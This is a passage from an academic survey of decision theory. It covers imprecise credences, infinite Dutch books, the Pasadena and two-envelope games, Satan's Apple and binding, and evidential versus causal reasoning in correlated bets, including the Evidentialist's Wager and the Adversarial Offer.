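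Elga uses these bets to attack imprecise credences, which have an intuitive appeal. Suppose a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that this evidence does not justify any exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, even for someone with unlimited computing power. They would represent a reasonable opinion by an interval, such as 10 to 80 per cent, or by a set of credence functions. Elga replies that perfect rationality requires precise credences, although he allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones.

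Elga argues that nobody has an acceptable rule for how an agent with imprecise credences should choose. If she decides on both bets at once, she can easily see that taking both is better than taking neither, since it is worth $5 more on every credence in her interval. Elga therefore offers the bets one after the other. Permissive rules then let her refuse both, because each bet has positive expected value on some credences in her interval and negative expected value on others.

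A strict rule could prevent this by requiring her to use the midpoint of her interval, 45 per cent, at which both bets are worth taking. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste must be worth exactly $45 to her. Elga thinks that if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 45 per cent, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

He considers three rules that link the second choice to the first. Under the first rule, refusing Bet A narrows her interval to between 60 and 80 per cent, so she will want Bet B. He objects that choosing to wear a rain poncho should not make anyone more confident that it will rain. Under the second, refusing Bet A commits her to a plan to accept Bet B. Under the third, each refusal is rational but the pair is not. He argues against the second and third rules by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Bet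 B offers her the same possible gains and losses whether or not she has already refused Bet A. He concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept in one case and permit her to refuse in the other.

Isaac Levi, who proposed one of the permissive rules, had already accepted their consequence. He did not think an agent had to evaluate two separate decisions by the same probabilities. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes principles of rational choice that are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

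Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a different rule, under which the agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility. For an interval from 10 to 80 per cent, the lowest value of Bet A is 15 − 20 = −$5, and that of Bet B is 2.50 − 10 = −$7.50. She would refuse either bet if it were the only one on offer, but she would take the pair, which is worth $5 at every credence. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can accept the first as half of the pair. This seems a better answer than Levi's, because it is hard to see why someone who cares only about money should be free to give up a certain $5.

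### What a cautious agent does with the same bets

A risk-weighted agent with a precise credence behaves in much the same way. Let r(p) = p², as before. Each bet has a worse outcome of −$10 and a better one that is $25 higher, so

REU(A) = −10 + 25(1 − p)²

REU(B) = −10 + 25p²

At p = 0.5, both formulas again give −$3.75 for each bet, so she refuses each bet alone but accepts the pair. She would refuse each one alone at any p between about 0.37 and 0.63. If offered a single bet, she would accept Bet A below that range and Bet B above it.

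If she can choose among all four options, she takes both bets whenever p is between about 0.23 and 0.77, while the ordinary agent does so only between 0.4 and 0.6. Each bet insures her against losing the other, and insurance is worth more to someone who dislikes risk. Elga's claim that an agent with a precise credence will find at least one of the bets attractive by itself therefore depends on the ordinary expected utility formula as well as on the credence being precise.

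### Infinitely many good bets

In 1999 Vann McGee described a Dutch book that works even against an agent whose credences obey the laws of probability. In the retelling by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, someone will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers an infinite series of bets on when that will be. The first four are:

| | Tails on toss 1 (chance 1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) |
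|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 |

A blank means that the bet is void. Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has a chance of 0. The expected values are:

Bet 1: 1/2 × 3 = $1.50

Bet 2: 1/4 × 9 − 1/2 × 4 = $0.25

Bet 3: 1/8 × 21 − 1/4 × 10 = $0.125

Bet 4: 1/16 × 45 − 1/8 × 22 = $0.0625

The values keep halving but are always positive, so every bet looks worth taking. Suppose the agent takes them all, and the first tails comes on toss 3. She wins $21 on Bet 3 and loses $22 on Bet 4, and every other bet is void. She loses $1 overall whichever toss is the first to land tails, because the loss on each bet is $1 more than the prize on the bet before. If the coin never lands tails, she loses $1 on Bet 1. She is therefore $1 poorer in every state, so the whole set is worth −$1 on every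 version of expected utility, even though the values of the separate bets add up to $2.

The earlier proof that a coherent agent avoids Dutch books does not extend to this case, because it added together the expected payoffs of a finite set of bets. Suppose the agent accepts only the first ten bets. She loses $1 if the first tails comes on any of the first nine tosses, which has a chance of 511/512, and wins $3,069 if it comes on the tenth, which has a chance of 1/1,024. The ten bets together therefore have an expected value of just under $2. Each further bet makes the big prize larger and less likely, and the expected value stays just under $2. But if she accepts infinitely many bets, there is no last one, so whenever she wins a prize she also loses the next bet.

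The standard solution is to require that utility be bounded, so that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Suppose dollars won or lost beyond the first 1,000 make no difference to the agent. Bet 9 loses $766 with a chance of 1/256 and wins $1,533 with a chance of 1/512. Its expected utility is then 1,000/512 − 766/256, or about −1.04, so she refuses it and all the bets after it.

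Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to require this. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem coherent, but if his credences match the objective chances, only an unbounded utility function can represent them. They also show how to build a similar puzzle for people with bounded utilities. Divide Bet 2 among four people, who each risk $1 to win $2.25, divide Bet 3 among ten people, who each risk $1 to win $2.10, and so on. Everyone has a bet with a positive expected value, and the person offering the bets still collects $1 in total whatever happens. The trouble, they conclude, has less to do with unbounded utility than with the fact that infinitely many expected values need not add up to the expected value of the whole. (This variant needs infinitely many bettors, so it does not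 show that one agent with bounded utility could fall into the trap.)

Their own solution starts from a puzzle without any probabilities. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking piece 1, because one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. The same is true of every other piece, yet if she takes them all she must leave the Garden.

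Arntzenius and colleagues infer that someone making infinitely many choices at once should compare complete sets of choices, and may rationally depart from what is best for each choice considered separately. In McGee's case, accepting every bet is worse than accepting none, and accepting none is worse than accepting any finite number. Any finite set of bets can be improved by adding another bet, so no set is best. Some sets have no defined value. If the agent accepts only the odd-numbered bets, the terms are 1.50 − 2.50 + 2.625 − 2.875 and so on, and their running total does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this because they see no intuitive answer that the theory fails to give.

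They describe their solution as ordinary causal decision theory, carefully applied. An evidentialist can adopt it unchanged, because accepting the bets provides no evidence about the coin.

A risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² avoids McGee's book only because of the particular amounts. Bet 1 is worth 1/4 × 3 = $0.75 to her. Bet 2 has three possible outcomes, −$4, $0 and $9. She has a 1/2 chance of getting at least $0 and a 1/4 chance of getting $9, so its value is −4 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/16 × 9, or about −$2.44. Raising the prize from $9 to $49 would bring the value up to about $0.06. Bet 3 would then need a $50 loss and a still larger prize. As Beckstead and Thomas (2020) explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, a prize with probability p contributes r(p) times its utility, so some prize will be large enough if r(p) is above 0 and utility has no upper limit.

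### Two lottery tickets

In the two-envelope paradox, someone who holds one of two sums of money seems to have a reason to swap it for the other, and then an equally good reason to swap back. Arntzenius and colleagues adapt a version by John Broome in which the sums are the payoffs of two lottery tickets. For each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is a chance of 1/8 × (3/4)ⁿ that ticket A pays $2ⁿ and ticket B pays twice as much, and an equal chance that the payoffs are reversed. The agent owns ticket A, and the lottery officials offer her ticket B in exchange for A and one cent.

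Suppose that A pays $4. Then B pays $8 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 4/7, so its expected value is 24/7 + 8/7 = 32/7, or about $4.57. She would gain 57 cents by swapping, or 56 after paying the cent. The first few cases are:

| Ticket A pays | Chance | Expected gain from swapping, before the cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/8 | $1.00 |
| $2 | 7/32 | $0.29 |
| $4 | 21/128 | $0.57 |
| $8 | 63/512 | $1.14 |

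From here on, the gain doubles with each row. The expected gain from swapping is positive whatever her ticket pays, so it seems that she should swap without looking at it. But the set-up treats the two tickets alike, so the same table would imply that the owner of B should swap for A. Someone who made both exchanges would have her original ticket and be two cents poorer.

The two tables group the same terms differently. Each term is a possible gain or loss from the first swap, multiplied by its chance. The states where the tickets pay $1 and $2 contribute +1/8 and −1/8, those with $2 and $4 contribute +3/16 and −3/16, and those with $4 and $8 contribute +9/32 and −9/32. If we group the states by their pair of amounts, every group comes to 0, and so does the total. If we group them by what A pays, the groups come to 1/8, 1/16, 3/32 and so on, and the total grows without limit. If we group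 them by what B pays, we get the same sums with a minus sign, and the total falls without limit.

Jeffrey's formula was supposed to give the same answer however the agent divides the possibilities into states. The proof regroups the terms of a sum, which is safe for a finite sum but not for the infinite sum here. A causal theorist has the same problem because she gives the lottery results the same weights. John Norton, in *Exchange paradox*, argues that the conditional gains give no reason to swap, because the decision has to rest on their total, which has no meaningful value.

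But if she looks at ticket A and finds that it pays $4, her expected gain from swapping is a definite 57 cents, so she should swap. She can foresee that she would want to swap after seeing any amount, and that if she looked at ticket B instead, she would want to keep A. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that she can therefore control which ticket she will prefer by choosing which one to look at. They find this strange but accept it as a consequence of unbounded utility.

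The apparent gain from swapping disappears if there is a largest prize. Suppose the officials remove all the pairs above $4 and $8 and scale up the remaining chances in proportion. Before the scaling, the cases where A pays $1, $2 and $4 contribute 1/8 + 1/16 + 3/32 = 9/32 to the value of swapping. In the remaining case, A pays $8 and swapping is certain to lose $4, which contributes −9/32. On average, then, she gains nothing by swapping.

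### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, invented a game in which the order of the terms is the whole problem. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the agent wins $2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even:

| Number of tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | +$2 | −$2 | +$2.67 | −$4 |
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
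| Payoff × chance | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 |

Added in this order, the terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on approach the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 and so on. Each term is half the corresponding term in the first series, so the total is about 0.35. If the game costs 50 cents to play, the agent should accept if she sums the terms in the first order but decline if she uses the second.

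We can arrange the terms to give any total. The gains alone add up to infinity, and the losses alone to minus infinity. To reach a total of 5, for instance, we add gains until we pass 5, then losses until we drop below it, then more gains, and so on. Because the terms shrink toward zero, the total closes in on 5. Mathematicians call this kind of series conditionally convergent.

No version of expected utility specifies an order of summation, because each sums over an unordered set of states. Nover and Hájek conclude that the game has no expected value and that decision theory gives no guidance about it when it should. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) instead argues that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts and is rightly sensitive to order.

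The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game after every sequence of tosses. It is obviously better, but neither game has an expected value, so a theory that compares expected values cannot rank it higher. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, discuss Terrence Fine's proof that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, even ones that rank Pasadena above Altadena. In *Perplexing expectations*, they suggest that further axioms might settle how much the Pasadena game is worth.

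Mark Colyvan proposes comparing two acts without working out each act's value. The agent takes the difference between their utilities in each state, multiplies it by the state's probability and adds up the results, as in the earlier argument about dominance. For Altadena and Pasadena every difference is 1, so Altadena is better by 1 in whatever order we add the terms. The method fails if each game uses its own coin, because a large win in one may then coincide with a large loss in the other, and the sum of the differences again has no definite value.

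In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham repairs this by comparing outcomes by rank. He lines up each act's outcomes from worst to best, gives each outcome a width equal to its probability, and adds up the differences between the two lines. Altadena comes out better by 1 whether or not the games share a coin.

Neither method determines whether the agent should play the Pasadena game or do nothing. To settle this, Meacham borrows an idea from Kenny Easwaran, which is to calculate the expected value using only payoffs up to a certain size, whether gains or losses, and find the value this approaches as the limit rises. In the Pasadena game the payoffs never shrink in size as the number of tosses goes up, so this restores the original order and gives 0.69. On this approach, the agent should pay 50 cents to play. Easwaran is undecided because he knows of no principled argument for valuing acts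 this way, but Meacham finds the method plausible even without one.

Meacham uses evidential weights but wants both evidential and causal theorists to be able to use his solution, and he says that adapting it to causal theory is straightforward. The choice of version does affect Colyvan's method, which requires the states to have the same probability whichever act the agent performs. The method therefore does not apply to Newcomb's problem if the weights are evidential, but causal weights avoid this difficulty.

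### What the cures cost

According to *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, the two-envelope and Pasadena puzzles both depend on quantities that are unbounded in expectation. So does their ancestor, the St Petersburg game, which pays $2 if a coin first lands tails on toss 1, $4 on toss 2, $8 on toss 3 and so on. Each toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* discusses bounding utility, ignoring small probabilities, and Colyvan's method of comparing acts by their differences.

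The last of these has a surprising consequence in Meacham's version. Suppose the agent may either play the St Petersburg game or play it and then go double or nothing on a second fair coin. Doubling turns prizes of $2, $4 and $8 into $4, $8 and $16, each with half its former chance. This leaves her chances of winning $4, $8 and every larger prize unchanged, but replaces a 1/2 chance of $2 with a 1/2 chance of nothing. By Meacham's method the second option is worse by $1, even though doubling at even odds seems fair whatever she has won. He accepts this, arguing that the alternative is to let something other than the probabilities and utilities of outcomes decide between two acts, which he thinks would be worse. Several other authors prefer to give up his principle.

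Bounding utility prevents all of these puzzles for a single agent, but Beckstead and Thomas show that it can require her to give up an enormous possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. Suppose that 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring her very close to the upper limit of utility. One option gives her 10¹⁰ happy years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. She must prefer the first, because the additional years would add almost nothing to her utility, while the additional hour of misery would lower it noticeably.

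If her utility has no upper bound, the St Petersburg game is worth more to her than any prize it can pay, so she would prefer another turn to whatever she won.

Ignoring small probabilities would also stop McGee's book. An agent who disregarded chances below 1 in 100 would refuse Bet 7, because she would count the 1/64 chance of losing it but not the 1/128 chance of winning. However, Beckstead and Thomas point out that whether an outcome falls below such a threshold depends on how finely we describe it. A guaranteed year of happy life can also be described as a trillion slightly different possible lives, each with a tiny probability, and she cannot ignore them all. They suggest ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then an agent will prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just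 below it.

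## Bets where one choice is evidence about other choices

The argument that the versions agree about ordinary bets assumed that the agent cares about nothing else that depends on her choice. A bet on a fair coin can violate this assumption even though accepting it tells her nothing about the coin. Accepting may be evidence that she will accept similar bets later, or that people who think as she does are accepting theirs. Such choices are correlated, meaning that each is evidence about the others but does not cause them. If the agent cares about their combined result, evidential and causal theory may recommend different choices.

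### Satan's Apple, one piece at a time

Eve wants as much apple as possible but must leave the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she chooses all her pieces at once, she can avoid expulsion by picking a large finite set. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a version in which Satan offers her the pieces one after another. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) specifies that Satan offers half the apple after one minute, a quarter 30 seconds later, an eighth 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has made every offer by the end of the second minute. Eve's utility is the fraction of the apple she takes, minus 10 if she is expelled.

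| Pieces Eve takes | Total utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first 10 | 0.999 |
| The first 20 | 0.999999 |
| All of them | −9 |

The totals approach 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking them all is worth −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this kind of drop "discontinuity at infinity".

Whether Eve should take piece 1 depends on how she thinks taking it will affect her later choices. If taking it would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse, since 0 is better than −9. But the influence would have to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if, after refusing piece 1, she still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

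Now suppose she is certain that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choice about any other. Arntzenius and colleagues call this the "no influence" case. Taking any one piece never changes whether she must leave, so taking piece 1 gives her an extra 1/2, and she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. Someone could win a dollar from her in the same way by offering her McGee's coin bets one at a time.

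Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires Eve to do this. Resolving to stop after a million pieces would not save her, because she would be free to change her mind and would have a good reason to when Satan offered the next piece.

An evidentialist will also take every piece if she regards her choices as evidentially independent, as Meacham stipulates. But it would be strange for Eve to believe this about her own choices. She faces almost the same question at piece 2 as at piece 1, with the same wants, so taking piece 1 is surely some evidence that she will take the rest. If she treats taking it as conclusive evidence that she will take the rest, and refusing it as conclusive evidence that she will refuse the rest, then taking has an expected utility of −9 and refusing has 0, so an evidentialist would refuse. A causal theorist can agree about the evidence and still take the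 piece.

It is not obvious how much of her own future conduct an evidentialist should treat as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study artificial agents whose acts and experiences may both depend on some hidden fact. To adapt their model to bets, suppose that someone plans to bet on a fair coin today and tomorrow, and will learn tonight whether she carries a gene associated with compulsive gambling. Her credence that she carries it is 0.5, but 0.55 conditional on betting today and 0.8 conditional on betting on both days. One extension of evidential theory conditions only on her next act, so it gives a weight of 0.55 to learning that she carries the gene, while another conditions on her whole plan and gives it 0.8. Everitt and colleagues find only one natural extension of causal theory, which gives it 0.5 because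 intervening on her bets would be no evidence about her genes.

### Advisor 37

Arntzenius and colleagues try to make the "no influence" verdict easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors who want only what is best for her. Each advisor decides about one piece, in a separate cubicle, at the same time as the others. Advisor 37 is certain he cannot influence the rest. We can even suppose that the others have already decided and only his piece remains. On the causal view, he should take it.

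But if he thinks the other advisors resemble him, refusing would make him more confident that they are refusing too. With Meacham's numbers, piece 37 is worth 1/2³⁷, about seven trillionths of a unit. Suppose the others will either all take their pieces, leaving Eve at about −9, or all refuse, leaving her at about 0. Refusing then has the higher evidential expected utility even if it lowers his credence that they all take their pieces by only one in a trillion. For advisor 1, whose piece is half the apple, refusing would have to lower that credence by about five percentage points.

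Arntzenius and colleagues mention this reason for refusing but reject it in a sentence, because they are causal decision theorists and refusing doesn't cause anyone else to refuse. They give no separate argument, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist can point out that Eve would stay in the Garden if all the advisors reasoned as she does and were similar enough, but a causal theorist can reply that each of those advisors gave up a piece of apple without improving anything.

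### Binding, and Meacham's objection

According to Arntzenius and colleagues, Eve is rational in the "no influence" case but can't bind herself, meaning she can't make a choice now that irrevocably fixes her later ones. If she could bind herself at the start, she could commit to the first million pieces and no more. Philosophers usually illustrate binding with Ulysses, who expected the Sirens to distort his values. Binding would also help Eve, even though her values never change and she never reasons badly.

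Meacham draws a general claim from this, which he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. He rejects it because an agent who can bind herself has more acts to choose from, and so faces a different decision problem. Saying that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself just means that she would have been fine in a different situation. He makes the same objection to the coin toss that Harper suggested in Death in Damascus, because the original problem did not include that option.

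Under the Binding Principle, some very odd behaviour would also be no objection to causal theory. In a case that Meacham adapts from Reed Richter, the man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from either, with five hours left before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. Each step towards Aleppo is evidence that he will end up there, and therefore that Death is waiting there. So a causal theorist turns back towards Damascus, until the same reasoning turns him round again. He spends four hours like this, tired and thirsty, and then hurries to the nearer city. (The man might foresee that he will turn round, so Meacham adds a chance of involuntary steps in a random direction, which makes each step real evidence of where he will finish.) The principle applies to the wasted hours because he would walk straight to one city if he could bind himself.

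Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But he thinks another theory can avoid Eve's. His "committal decision theory" evaluates whole strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face:

C(σ) = Σₓ w₀(x, σ) · u₀(x)

Here σ is a strategy, x is a possible world, u₀ is the agent's initial utility function, and w₀(x, σ) is the weight on x when she evaluates σ by her initial credences. The weights may be evidential or causal. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. Eve has no best strategy, so Meacham lets her settle for one that is good enough, such as taking the first 100 pieces. The theory recommends the act that the agent would have bound herself to perform, even if she never made a plan and has no willpower.

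Meacham admits that this theory also has counterintuitive results. On this theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar should go there and not drink, even if she expects that she would drink. Eve should refuse piece 101, although taking it would not make her worse off. Meacham seems right that Eve's expulsion counts against the standard theory, whether or not binding would have prevented it, but it is less clear that refusing a harmless piece of apple is a better result.

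### Many people with the same bet

Correlation between choices does not always make the theories disagree. Suppose 10,000 people are each offered a bet that wins $11 or loses $10 on the flip of their own fair coin. One bet is worth 5.50 − 5 = $0.50 on average, and either result is $10.50 away from that average, so its standard deviation is $10.50. If everyone accepts, the average total is 10,000 × 0.50 = $5,000. The standard deviation of a sum of independent bets grows only with the square root of their number, so the total's standard deviation is 100 × 10.50 = $1,050. A single bettor has an even chance of losing money, but the group loses money only if its total is almost five standard deviations below average, which has a chance of about one in a million.

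Imagine that one of these people cares about the total and counts every dollar equally, whoever wins it. Let d be the difference between her credence that another person accepts, conditional on accepting herself, and the same credence conditional on declining. Assume that d is the same for all 9,999 others. The advantage of accepting over declining is then

evidential: 0.50 × (1 + 9,999d)

causal: 0.50

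If d is 0, both figures are $0.50. If d is 0.01, the evidential figure is about $50.50, and if d is 1, it is $5,000. Correlation multiplies the evidentialist's figure but does not change its sign, so she and the causal theorist both accept. If she cared only about her own winnings, she would leave the other bets out of the calculation, and both figures would be $0.50 whatever d was. If the bets instead won $10 and lost $11, both would decline.

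The evidential figure can become negative if the others tend to do the opposite of what she does. With d = −0.01, it is about −$49.50. The evidentialist then declines a good bet because declining is evidence that other people are accepting theirs.

It can also change if the values do not simply add up. Suppose that the organiser fines the group $20,000 if more than 9,000 people accept, and that the agent is certain the others will either all accept or all decline, matching her choice. For an evidentialist, accepting is worth 5,000 − 20,000 = −$15,000 and declining is worth 0. For a causal theorist, accepting is still better by $0.50, because her own bet cannot trigger the fine. If the others all accept, the group pays it anyway, and if they all decline, one bet is far too few. The two theories disagree here even though the bet is on a fair coin. Eve's advisors are in the same position, since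 the harm depends on how many of them take their pieces and no single piece makes the difference.

### When the bettor is risk-averse

The spread of the total matters to a risk-averse agent even if values add up. Take the 10,000 bets without the fine, and suppose she uses Buchak's risk-weighted formula with r(p) = p². One bet by itself is worth −10 + 0.25 × 21 = −$4.75, so she would decline it. For this r, the value of any gamble equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. The total from 10,000 bets is therefore worth roughly 5,000 − 1,050/√π, or $4,408. An evidentialist who is sure that the others will choose as she does compares $4,408 with nothing, and accepts. Accepting becomes the better choice at about 140 bettors.

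Wilkinson generalises this into an argument that evidentialists must be risk-neutral in moral decisions. Older arguments of this type, which his companion paper *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022) examines, rely on one person making a long series of decisions. Wilkinson's relies on other people's decisions, so it applies even to someone who makes only one decision.

He concedes that the argument often fails with finitely many correlated agents. There may be too few of them for a very cautious agent, the options may have exactly the same expected value, or r may jump near a probability of 1. He therefore appeals to cosmological theories on which the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people who face the same decision.

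Total value is then infinite whatever they all choose, so he compares infinite outcomes using a principle called Expansionism. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if, for any starting point, the value inside a region growing outward from that point eventually becomes and stays greater in the first outcome. By the law of large numbers, if all the correlated agents choose the option with the higher expected value, the outcome will be better in this sense, with probability 1, than if they all chose the other. There is no longer any risk to avoid, so a risk-averse theory has to recommend the same option as a risk-neutral one.

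Besides counting distant benefits in full, Wilkinson assumes that more agents tend to choose as the decision-maker does than tend to do the opposite. He defends this by induction, since someone who thought most distant agents were her opposites would be treating her own position as surprisingly special. He argues that even a 0.001 probability that the universe is infinite is enough for his conclusion, unless the decision-maker is extremely averse to risk.

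As with the tickle defence, one might object that she learns about the others from her own inclinations, so her choice gives her no further evidence. Wilkinson answers that similar agents resemble her both in their inclinations and in how they respond to them, and that she learns how she responds only by choosing.

The argument may also depend less on evidential theory than it seems to. Suppose a risk-averse causal theorist evaluates the total for the whole group and is certain that the 9,999 others will accept. Her own bet would add $0.50 to the expected total but only about five cents to its standard deviation. The risk-weighted value of the total would rise by about $0.47, so she accepts too. Wilkinson sets aside other sources of uncertainty in the world, saying that they only provide further reason to be risk-neutral. That may be true, but some of them also give causal theorists reason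 to be risk-neutral.

### The evidentialist's wager

Higher stakes also matter to someone unsure which theory is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should usually act as evidential theory recommends, even if she thinks causal theory is much more likely to be correct.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, forecast that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential theory, taking only B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so taking only B is better by 8.8 lives. Under causal theory, taking both is better by one life.

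Suppose that the agent's credence in evidential theory is only 0.01. One way to hedge is to multiply each theory's expected value by her credence in the theory and add the results:

M(A) = P(evidential) · V_evidential(A) + P(causal) · V_causal(A)

One-boxing then gains 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and loses 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both boxes. For one-boxing to be the better choice, the evidential stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large. But other people may face similar problems, now or in the future. If n of them do, and her one-boxing raises by 0.01 the probability that each of them one-boxes, the evidential stakes are multiplied by 1 + 0.01n, while the causal stakes stay the same. One-boxing is then better if n is more than 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues think n is probably far larger, and they cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

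The wager also applies to the coin bet with the fine. Declining is better by $15,000 on evidential theory, and accepting is better by $0.50 on causal theory, so hedging favours declining for anyone whose credence in evidential theory is above about 1 in 30,000. Without the fine, both theories recommend accepting, so hedging makes no difference.

The argument assumes that an agent ought to hedge between decision theories. In support, MacAskill and colleagues describe a Newcomb problem with $980,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxing and two-boxing both have an evidential value of $990,000, but two-boxing is worth $980,000 more under causal theory. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident in evidential theory seems to have good reason to take both boxes, since by that theory she loses nothing. They also imagine that,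 before choosing between the boxes of medicine, the agent can pay $5 for a book from the future that proves which theory is correct. Both theories imply that she should save her $5 and choose at once, which looks reckless when lives are at stake.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" also needs a common scale for comparing the causal and evidential stakes. It argues that the two theories differ over probabilities and not over value, so a life saved counts the same in both calculations. To answer the suspicion that this scale is rigged in favour of evidential theory, it gives a case in which correlation lowers the evidential stakes. An agent faces a Newcomb problem with $10,000 and $20,000 in the boxes, and gives her winnings to charity. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and spends his winnings undoing the charity's work. The causal stakes are $10,000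 with or without the twin, but he reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800.

MacAskill and colleagues do not claim to have shown that agents ought to hedge. Someone unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is right may also be unsure how to hedge, or whether to hedge at all rather than follow the theory she finds most probable. She would then need a further theory to handle that uncertainty, and another to handle her uncertainty about that one. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

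The wager faces another difficulty if the universe is infinite. To apply it there, "The Evidentialist's Wager" compares acts by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent, much as Expansionism compares outcomes. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. If we move the people whom anti-correlated agents save closer to the agent than those whom correlated agents save, the comparison reverses, although nobody is better or worse off. Expansionism also depends on where people are, so Wilkinson's argument may face a similar problem.

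The wager may also give too much weight to very small credences. If 10¹⁶ people faced similar problems and their choices correlated with the agent's as weakly as above, a credence of one in a trillion in evidential theory would be enough to make her one-box. Unbounded utilities are troublesome because of such tiny probabilities of enormous value. An agent who ignores these probabilities when she bets on coins could reasonably ignore them here too, but that would not let her avoid the wager's conclusion if her credence in evidential theory were 1 per cent.

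## Bets offered by someone who predicts the choice

An agent's choice can be evidence about a prediction as well as about other people's choices, and the predictor may also be the one selling the bet. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives money away, and causal theorists get less of it than evidentialists but don't lose any. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet on which a causal theorist can expect to lose money that she could have kept by declining.

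### The Adversarial Offer

A seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each. A buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. So if he predicted that she would buy box 1, only box 2 contains money, and if he predicted that she would buy neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that the prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise her choice in a way that he can't foresee.

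Whichever box she buys, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong. The evidential expected utility of buying either one is therefore

V(buy) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = 0.75 − 1 = −$0.25

Declining is worth 0, so an evidentialist declines.

A causal theorist uses her plain credences about a prediction that she can no longer affect. Let p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ her credence that he predicted she would buy neither. Then

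V(buy box 1) = 3(p₀ + p₂) − 1

V(buy box 2) = 3(p₀ + p₁) − 1

Since the three credences add up to 1, the two values add up to 1 + 3p₀ dollars, which is at least $1. So at least one of the boxes is worth $0.50 or more, whatever she believes about the prediction. For example, if p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.3 and p₀ is 0.2, box 1 is worth $0.50 and box 2 is worth $1.10, so she buys box 2. After paying, she agrees with the seller that box 2 is probably empty, and wishes she had bought box 1.

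Buying a box has no influence on what is in it, so causal independence holds. Evidential independence fails, because her credence that box 2 is full is 0.7 before she chooses and 0.25 conditional on buying it. A full box wins her $2 and an empty one loses her $1, so the threshold is 1/3, as in Alma's bet on the coin. The seller chose terms that put the evidential weight below this threshold and the causal weight on at least one box above it.

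Declining is also awkward. An agent who has decided to decline should think that each box has a probability of at least 0.75 of containing $3, so that buying it has an expected gain of at least $1.25. A causal theorist can therefore complain that the evidentialist turns down two boxes she believes are bargains. But if the evidentialist changed her mind and bought one, she would then think it was probably empty.

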